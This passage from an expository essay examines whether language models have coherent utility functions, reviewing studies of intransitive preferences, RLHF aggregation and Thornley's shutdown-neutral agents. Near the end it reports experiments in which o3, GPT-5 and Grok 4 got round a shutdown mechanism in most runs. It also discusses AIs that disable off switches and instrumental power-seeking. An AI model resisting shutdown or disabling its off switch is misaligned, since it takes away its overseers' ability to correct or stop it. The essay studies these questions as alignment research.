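The model chooses A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. If it had a single noisy ranking, it would choose A over C at least 70% of the time, but it does so only 40% of the time. A mix of different rankings can produce this pattern, just as voters with different rankings do in Condorcet's voting paradox.

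Chawla and colleagues averaged such shortfalls over all sets of three items. In nearly every combination of model and task, the average was too large for a single ranking to have produced by chance. When the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, it was too large in every combination, so a mixture of wordings can't be the whole explanation. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

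The test rules out any single ranking with the same kind of noise for every item, which includes the Bradley-Terry formula. It doesn't rule out the version of Thurstone's formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, because that version lets some outcomes be noisier than others. Suppose A and B have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, while C has an average of −0.1 and a variance of 10. Then A beats B 99% of the time but beats C only 64% of the time, although there is only one ranking. A circle like the one with the athlete is harder to reconcile with a single ranking. If the noise in each score is independent, the outcome with the higher average wins more than half the time whatever the variances are, so the outcomes can't beat one another in a circle.

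As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. For each answer, the model draws ranking k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows the ranking's Bradley-Terry scores:

P(x over y) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y)))].

They summarised each fit by its effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). This is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. The answers that people had given to the same moral dilemmas needed three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of about 2.6. The largest group of answers protected children and pregnant women, and the next largest protected doctors and executives. For the language models, the numbers were as follows, with stars where the fitting procedure did not converge well:

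| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14) | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS (20) | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31) | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 (7) | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14) | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35) | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

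Adding rankings always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so the researchers also held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices between them. The mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. It improved predictions most on moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations, even though the fits had also found several rankings in most models for those two topics. The exact counts therefore deserve less trust than the general finding. Counts near five are especially doubtful because, on artificial data, the procedure recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

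### What the extra rankings are

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". The model was trained on text by millions of people with conflicting values, and may have kept several of their outlooks. If so, unlike in an ordinary parliament, a single randomly chosen outlook decides each question, as in linear pooling, and none has the veto that members of Wentworth's committee have.

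The factual questions make it hard to treat every ranking as a subagent with values. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver 41st of the 50 cities in its main ranking but third in two others, nearly level with New York. The model has probably picked up conflicting information, and different questions bring out different pieces of it. This explanation doesn't require a part of the model that wants Denver to be bigger. Some of its moral rankings could have the same origin. The researchers say they are describing behaviour and not making claims about mechanism, and they haven't checked the rankings against the models' reasoning or internal activity.

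Model size may matter as well. The largest of these models has 35 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading systems, and Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with capability. Gemma 4 had one ranking on moral dilemmas, where the older and smaller Gemma 3 had about two. However, Gemma 4 had about three rankings for jokes, and the still larger Qwen 3.6 had nearly three for moral dilemmas. Even Gemma 4's moral choices failed the transitivity test, so something other than a mixture of rankings must be disturbing them, possibly correlated noise. For example, a passing change in how much age matters cancels out if both people in a dilemma are elderly, because it affects their scores equally, but not if only one is.

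Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five widely used models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on violations of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. One short scenario represented each principle, and the model had to choose the worse of two violations. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of asking repeatedly.

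| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| On every pair, the model follows one ranking at least half the time | 36 of 60 |
| On every pair, the model follows one ranking at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings gives exactly the model's probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The last result isn't evidence for a single ranking over several, although it seems to conflict with Chawla and colleagues, since any mixture of the kind they fitted would meet the mixture requirement. The 50% requirement concerns only which option is more likely to be chosen, while the mixture requirement concerns exact probabilities. A model that always chose x over y and y over z, but chose x over z only half the time, would meet the 50% requirement. No mixture could reproduce its choices, because every ranking in the mixture would have to put x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. Thurstone's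 formula and the Bradley-Terry formula are also mixtures of rankings, since each draw of the noise puts the options in some order, so they could fit at most the same 13 sets exactly. Chawla and colleagues measured how well mixtures predict choices, and a mixture can predict better than one ranking even when neither is exactly right.

Reversing the order of the options in each pair changed the model's ranking, or whether it had one at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. With one set of scenarios, xAI's model Grok rated the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

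Averaging over the two orders can create a ranking that neither contains. These invented figures show how:

| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Reverse order | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Each order gives circular preferences, but the average puts X above Y and Y above Z. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of these models, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's 12 sets. This is a serious concern for Mazeika and colleagues, who also combined answers across orders. An averaged utility function may describe a model's tendencies over many questions well but predict its next answer poorly.

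The models in this experiment answered without reasoning first, so they may have done worse than they could have. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, following one ranking at least half the time in 10 of its 12 sets and at least 90% of the time in six.

Language models choose more consistently when the options come with clear numbers. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments with stated returns and risks. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and every model was averse to risk. But how strongly a model preferred an option could change when the option was moved in the list, or when an investment plainly worse than another was added. These added investments were decoys, similar to the ones that swayed lone ants. They mostly changed the strength of a preference, and reversed it only when two options were nearly tied.

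### Prices that don't add up

Some of the inconsistency depends on the kind of answer requested. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked in two ways what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $200 for one room and $260 for another. If both rooms cost $180, the model should also estimate that the second could cost $60 more before the person stopped preferring it.

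The two kinds of answer often disagreed. The researchers gave each item the dollar value that best fitted the model's answers, and the typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, the two kinds of answer gave reliably different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons and reliably favoured opposite options in 2% to 13%.

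These are judgements of someone else's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent. The test also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the person, and it includes no human answers for comparison. It does show that an assistant shopping for its user could act on different utility functions depending on how its software phrases the question.

### A ranking without a motive

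Even a perfectly consistent ranking might not represent a goal. Gemma 4's answers about city populations fit a single ranking best, and the scores come from the same formula that researchers use for moral choices. This doesn't suggest that Gemma 4 wants cities to be large, because the question was about size. Asking which of two outcomes a model "would prefer" may likewise elicit a judgement about which is better, or about what people usually say, and researchers can't use the formula to distinguish such a judgement from a desire.

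For an expected utility maximiser, there is a further consequence. Extra effort is worth

(increase in the chance of success) × (utility gained from success),

less whatever the effort costs. An agent that cares more about one outcome than another should therefore work at least as hard for it, and harder whenever the difference is enough to justify the cost.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first used Thurstone's formula to fit utilities to the models' choices about saving people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

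The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. The instructions described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged the two entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

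| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no sponsor | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). No model did reliably better for its preferred outcomes on any of the four tasks. But asking for effort reliably improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement.

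The models may not have believed in the sponsor. They did worse work when success would fund something harmful, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. This is evidence that they did believe in the sponsor, but it could also be a habit from training, which teaches models to resist harmful requests whether or not the harm is real. Also, many of the low-ranked outcomes were still good, such as saving lives in a less favoured country, and a model might try equally hard to save lives in either country, as a doctor would. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of these particular preferences on the quality of written work, but it doesn't show that models have no goals.

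A model's preferences may guide some kinds of behaviour, such as what it recommends, but not others, such as how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The museum-fire question from Mazeika and colleagues fits this pattern, since a model that names a painting is still saying which outcome is better.

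### How far a model's values reach

If one utility function controlled everything a model did, changing it in one setting should change the model's behaviour in others. Lindsey (2026), writing about the AI company Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values, "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey also reports that efforts to shape the character of the company's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a team's summary of its experience, not a controlled experiment, but it comes from people who can look inside the models they train. It suggests that much of what looks like a value is a collection of separately learned responses.

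Some changes made by training carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems devised training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the misbehaviour on a test the systems had not trained against, and in long conversations designed to provoke it. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change extended to new scenarios. A disposition such as honesty can thus be fairly general, but a model could have several general dispositions without trading them off against each other at a fixed rate.

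A few words in the instructions can also change a model's preferences drastically. When Tak and colleagues told a small reasoning model to feel fear, it refused almost every gamble, however favourable the odds. The model may just have been role-playing, but predictions based only on its usual attitude to risk would still have been wrong.

One model could produce all these findings if it has a broad ranking of outcomes that each question distorts a little. Suppose its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the wording, the order or the other option can shift a score by up to 1 point. Only outcomes less than 2 points apart, about 4% of all pairs, can then swap places. One utility function would predict nearly all the model's choices among hundreds of varied outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues and Zhou and Ackerman found. But seven moral violations of similar severity might all lie within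 a few points of each other, so the same small distortions could reverse a ranking or make it circular, as in the experiments by Chawla and colleagues and Wasson and colleagues.

The larger gaps that Ford and colleagues found involve two different calculations, a price and a difference in price, which a model may carry out separately. A ranking that shapes a model's answers to questions about outcomes also need not affect its effort. Training in one setting may change how the model responds there without changing its broad ranking. If every outcome included the exact question asked, a single utility function would fit the model's answers, but it could not predict how the model would answer a new question.

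## What follows for aligning AI and combining preferences

Aligning an AI means making it act as its users or makers want. If each of them has one utility function, the AI only has to learn it. But if a person is more like a committee, the AI could learn everything about them and still have to choose which part to serve.

### Doing what a person wants

In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) describe a person as having several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns what the parts want into actions. "What the person wants" could mean what this process produces, what the separate parts want, or what a better process would produce.

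An AI can go wrong by serving your request while ignoring most of the parts of your mind that produced it. Suppose you ask it to help you be more productive at work. Your friends, family and hobbies compete with work for your attention, so it gets you to stop caring about them. An AI that serves those parts can also go wrong. Suppose you ask it to choose a nice holiday for you and your partner. It simulates years of your inner debates, concludes that only a fear of living alone keeps you with him, and books somewhere horrible so that you will break up.

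Someone who thinks that each person has one utility function, even if it is hidden, can say that both AIs misread it. The remedy would be to work out what the person would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Yudkowsky's version of this idea is *coherent extrapolated volition*. Kulveit and Hadshar think it addresses the right problem, but that nobody has specified it well enough to train an AI on it. They also doubt that reflection has only one possible outcome. Sartre's young man might choose his mother after one course of reflection and his country after another, and be content with either choice. An AI that idealised his values would then be choosing them for him when it chose where his reflection should start.

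On the committee view, the AI should make only changes that help some part of the person and harm none. This protects every part, but it leaves the AI little to do when the parts are strongly opposed. The AI could do more if it let the parts bargain, with more time and computing power than a brain gives them. Kulveit and Hadshar object that some values are harder to work out than others, so the extra power might change the balance between the parts. They also find Critch and Russell's rule, which gives more weight to better forecasters, "somewhat cruel", because a part that needs most of its effort to work out what it values has less left for forecasting and would lose influence because its values are complicated.

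Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Jan Kulveit's dialogue on hierarchical agency, suggested that a good theory of when several agents count as one might remove the worry, because we could then treat a person as a single agent. But the theory would have to identify one set of goals for that agent, and in her own toy model, many goals can explain the same choice.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI should be aligned with the standards that suit its role instead of with preferences. A good assistant recognises that some choices are hard and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It would help Sartre's young man find out who could look after his mother and what the Free French would ask of him, then leave the decision to him. Tan and colleagues object to extending a single score to a whole life, but they accept an AI maximising one for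 narrow tasks such as buying groceries, because people readily trade quality against price.

Norms have a practical advantage here, because a rule against manipulating users would have stopped both the work assistant and the holiday planner without anyone having to settle what the user really wanted. But that question returns when norms conflict. Tan and colleagues also say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and an assistant that acts on this must decide which of the person's wishes express their values.

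### Training on many people's choices

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of replies, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. Developers then train the language model to produce replies with high scores. The comparisons come from many people, but the reward model gives each reply only one score.

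Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if the data contain every pair of replies equally often, such a reward model ranks replies by their average win rate against the others. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
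|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to both of the others.

This happens because of how the Bradley-Terry formula fits data. The best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted total of wins equal its actual total:

Σ over y of P(x over y) = Σ over y of 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(x) − θ(y))),

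where the left side comes from the data and θ is the fitted score. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, so the order of the scores must match the order of the totals. In the example, the fitted model predicts that people will choose A over B about 42% of the time. The true figure is 60%, but no set of three scores can fit all the comparisons at once.

B wins only because C is an option. Without C, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, so the method violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives condition. A's supporters can also gain by lying. If they claim to rank the replies A, C, B, the totals become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A wins.

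Whether A should win depends on how much people care. If the majority value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the minority value A at 0 and B at 1, then B has the higher average, by 0.94 to 0.6. If the majority instead value B at only 0.1 and the minority value A at 0.9, A has the higher average, by 0.96 to 0.46. Everyone's comparisons can be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility.

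The loss can be serious for minorities. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns in training to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but a few may never learn how they could afford college.

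### Keeping disagreement in view

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each reply a range of possible scores. They tested it on a dataset in which people had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model was not given the standard used for each comparison. In one version of the method, the replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on helpfulness alone, 77% after training on harmlessness alone, and 53% after training on both. The lower percentage for the combined data shows that the method could detect the mix of two standards.

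The range also helps with safety. Some prompts trick chatbots into giving harmful replies that look helpful. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful reply to such prompts 25% of the time. Another version of the new model, which judged each reply by the bottom end of its range, preferred it 13% of the time. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Judging a reply by its worst likely score comes close to giving each standard a veto, as in Wentworth's committee. That suits harmlessness, but when combining people's preferences, it could let a small group with extreme views block what everyone else wants.

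Other researchers have dropped the single score. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a reply, or a random mix of replies, that no other reply would beat more than half the time. In the example with A, B and C, it picks A. If three equal groups had the circular majority preferences of the company directors, it would pick each plan a third of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) divides the best average utility users could have had by the average that each training method gives them, and compares the methods in their worst cases. When people choose fairly reliably, the worst-case ratio is at least about twice as high for standard training as for Nash learning. This is a good reason to stop treating a crowd as one noisy person, though the worst case is little guide to how much an ordinary group of users loses.

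A parliament can represent disagreement within one person. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Toby Newberry and Toby Ord imagine someone who is unsure which moral view is right. She sends delegates for each view to a parliament, in proportion to how likely she thinks the view is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Ngo favours the same voting rule for subagents.

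Suppose someone gives one view 60% and another 40%, and the views disagree about two issues. The first issue is worth 10 on the 60% view and 1 on the 40% view. The values are reversed for the second issue.

| Procedure | Larger view | Smaller view |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each issue | 11 | 0 |
| Proportional chances, no deal | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Proportional chances, each view gives way on the issue it cares less about | 10 | 10 |

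Under majority rule, the larger of a person's two views has no reason to make a deal, because it can win every vote. If each view instead has a chance of deciding in proportion to its size, both gain from a deal, and, as in Nash's bargaining solution, nobody has to compare their units of utility. The result depends on how the person divides up the views and the issues, as it does when Garrabrant divides one person into aims.

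For society as a whole, Tan and colleagues propose that people negotiate norms for each type of AI system instead of combining everyone's preferences. Even if most users would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, copyright holders might have a veto. Harsanyi's sum requires someone to set the weights, and people who would never agree on weights may still agree on a few rules. When they can't agree even on rules, Tan and colleagues suggest using the rules they *would* agree on. But to work those out, an AI would have to estimate what people want and how strong their bargaining positions are, which brings back much of the problem the norms were meant to avoid.

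### An AI that is neutral about shutdown

Some researchers want to choose the form of an AI's goals as well as their content, so that a mistake in the content does less harm. In particular, they want people to be able to switch the AI off.

An AI with complete preferences ranks being shut down early against being shut down late. Unless it values the two exactly equally, it has a reason to prevent shutdown or to cause it, and even if it does, the smallest improvement to either will make it prefer that one. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley proposes leaving a gap in the AI's preferences here. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes that an AI should have preferences only between possible "lives" of the same length, and should choose at random between lives of different lengths, however good or bad either one is. The gaps in a person's preferences are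 usually narrower. For example, a million dollars would probably be enough to close the gap between the egg and the album.

In the real world an AI is seldom certain how long it will run. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an AI picks the option with the highest value of

Σ over lengths l of u(option, given length l).

The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so the AI behaves as if it couldn't change them. Suppose its only goal is to make paperclips, and it can spend some of its resources on disabling its off switch.

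| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips | Sum without the chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 100 | 10% | 19 | 110 |
| Disable the switch | 5 | 95 | 90% | 86 | 100 |

An expected utility maximiser disables the off switch, while Thornley's AI leaves it alone, even though its goal, making paperclips, is useless to people. This protection depends on resistance reducing the number of paperclips the AI can make, as it usually would, because disabling the switch takes resources.

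Thornley notes that the AI's preferences are complete once it is in use. They have gaps in simple choices between lives of known length, but the options it meets in practice are uncertain, and the sum ranks those. One rule can then account for its choices. This rule differs from expected utility as von Neumann and Morgenstern defined it because it ignores some of the probabilities.

To train such an AI, developers put it in the same small puzzle many times, hide its earlier choices from it, and pay it less for repeating a length. For a coin of value c, the reward is

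λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where i is the number of the attempt, a is how often the AI has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a life of this length, and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the AI chose the long one on its first two attempts. On the third, the long one pays 0.9 times the basic reward and the short one about 1.11 times. Because the AI can't remember what it chose, it does best to pick each length half the time and then collect as much as it can.

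Thornley, Roman and colleagues tried this on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained neural networks on grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. They measured *usefulness*, the share of available coins the agent collects given its lifespan, and *neutrality*, how evenly it chooses between lifespans, each with a maximum score of 1. On new grids, agents trained by two methods scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. Their usefulness was 11% and 18% higher than that of agents with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids. A language model that chose between five written plans scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

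These results show that training can produce the gap and that the gap carries over to new puzzles of the same kind. The agents were far too simple to resist a real shutdown. The claim that a capable AI would ignore its chances of shutdown still depends on Thornley's proof and its extra conditions.

### Objections to the proposal

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality makes an AI worse at its job. Suppose an AI can collect a coin worth 2 in a short life, or press a button to live longer and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 4. A neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 3 on average, yet it counts as perfectly useful, because usefulness is measured only among lives of the same length. If the second coin is worth 100, the averages are 100 and 51. Cullen and colleagues accept that expected coins would be closer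 to what people mean by usefulness, but an agent that scored well on that measure would have to prefer the longer life. Neutrality makes an AI less useful on tasks in which it could achieve more by keeping itself running, and on those tasks its makers may well want to decide for themselves whether it keeps running.

Thorstad also thinks the problem may be easier than Thornley suggests. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an AI that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to obey. This is plausible for an AI whose training has mostly succeeded, but Thornley wants a safeguard for an AI whose training has failed, such as the paperclip maker. It would treat the request only as a warning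 that someone was about to switch it off.

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents will remove the gaps in their preferences through contracts, and that incomplete preferences therefore can't provide such a safeguard unless someone finds a way around this argument. Thornley replies that an AI that sticks to its plans is safe from money pumps, so the threat of them gives it no reason to fill the gaps. Thornley adds that an engineer needn't care whether philosophers call this rational.

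Another proposal drops the continuity axiom. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, so that obeying an instruction about shutdown comes before any amount of success at the task. The AI should prefer to be on or off depending on the user's instruction. Giving each outcome a single number cannot represent this priority in choices between lotteries. Taken literally, the priority would also let the smallest change in the chance of disobedience outweigh any amount of useful work.

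Tan and colleagues extend Thornley's idea beyond shutdown. An AI that adds up its rewards across all its instructions has a reason to talk its user into giving easier ones. The researchers propose giving the AI complete preferences within each sequence of instructions and none between different sequences. They say it is still unclear how to build such preferences into a large system.

### Whether power-seeking needs a single utility function

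The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that an AI with almost any goal would want to avoid shutdown, because it can do more for the goal while it is running. Similar arguments apply to money, computing power and influence. The formal versions of these arguments assume something close to one global utility function. Cullen and colleagues point out that the theorems they cite about incentives to prevent or cause shutdown all require complete preferences.

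Some of these proofs work by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes being off the best outcome, swapping the values it gives to "off" and to some other lasting state produces a function that favours staying on. With many such states, most of the resulting functions favour staying on. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar applied this to trained AIs by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad replies that on this assumption someone who had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no more likely to leave an albino snake alone than to steal it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise argues that we can learn little about what an agent will do from what happens under most rearrangements of its values. Counting possible functions therefore gives only weak evidence about a real system,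 whether or not that system has a single function.

Bostrom's informal argument that an AI would resist shutdown doesn't require complete preferences. An agent could work like a committee in which one member wants paperclips, another wants staples, and the committee has no preference between the two. Both members get more of what they want if the machine stays on, so neither would veto disabling the off switch. An agent that maximized the product of its members' expected utilities would disable it too. Incomplete preferences make an AI safer only if it lacks preferences between the right options, which is why Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times.

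Having one utility function doesn't make an agent seek power either, by Shah's argument. Thorstad similarly argues that, for an agent with several goals, staying switched on may serve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes, so we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing its goals and how it weighs them. The danger depends more on what an AI cares about and how far ahead it plans than on whether its preferences form a single ranking.

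In experiments, an unfinished task and unclear instructions were apparently enough to make some language models resist shutdown, without any fixed ranking of all outcomes. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

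### Pressure to simplify values

Even if people could build safe AIs with committees, norms or gaps in their preferences, those AIs would have to compete with others. The computer scientist Wei Dai worries that agents with explicit utility functions can merge so easily that others might rewrite themselves as utility maximisers, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. They would probably rewrite themselves before they understood what their utility functions should be.

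When Alice and Bob's robot divided the cake, merging raised each person's expected payoff from 20 to 27. Suppose Alice can merge only if she first replaces her values with a simpler version. If that version captures 80% of what she cares about, her expected payoff, judged by her original values, is about 21.6, and she should agree. If it captures only 60%, her payoff is about 16.2, and she should refuse. She breaks even at about 74%, so she needs a good estimate of how much she would lose, and she can't make one if she doesn't yet understand her own values.

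Richard Ngo first thought that AIs with explicit utility functions would not be competitive enough to matter, much as programs built from hand-written rules have lost out to neural networks. On reflection, he took the worry more seriously. If a small council came to decide how advanced AI was used, a dictator could join in exchange for a seat, while a democracy might be divided over giving its current leader so much power. But he thinks merging depends more on having readable goals than on maximising expected utility.

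Ngo gives several reasons for hope. The universe has enough resources for many bargains that leave everyone better off. Most existing agents don't want their goals simplified, so they share an interest in limiting this kind of competition. And powerful agents might keep devoting some resources to the values of their weaker predecessors, so that each generation has less reason to fight the next. Ngo calls this arrangement the "generational contract".

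The first reason won't persuade an agent that values every extra galaxy as much as the last, because it would still want the rest of a huge universe after getting a large share. Limiting competition requires enforceable agreements, and the generational contract relies on later agents to honour a bargain after the earlier ones can no longer punish them. Another participant in the discussion thought that people might not need to simplify their values. An AI could follow a simple instruction to keep humans alive and return the resources to them later, and the humans could work out what they wanted in their own time. This would protect complicated values from competition if the AI reliably returned the resources.
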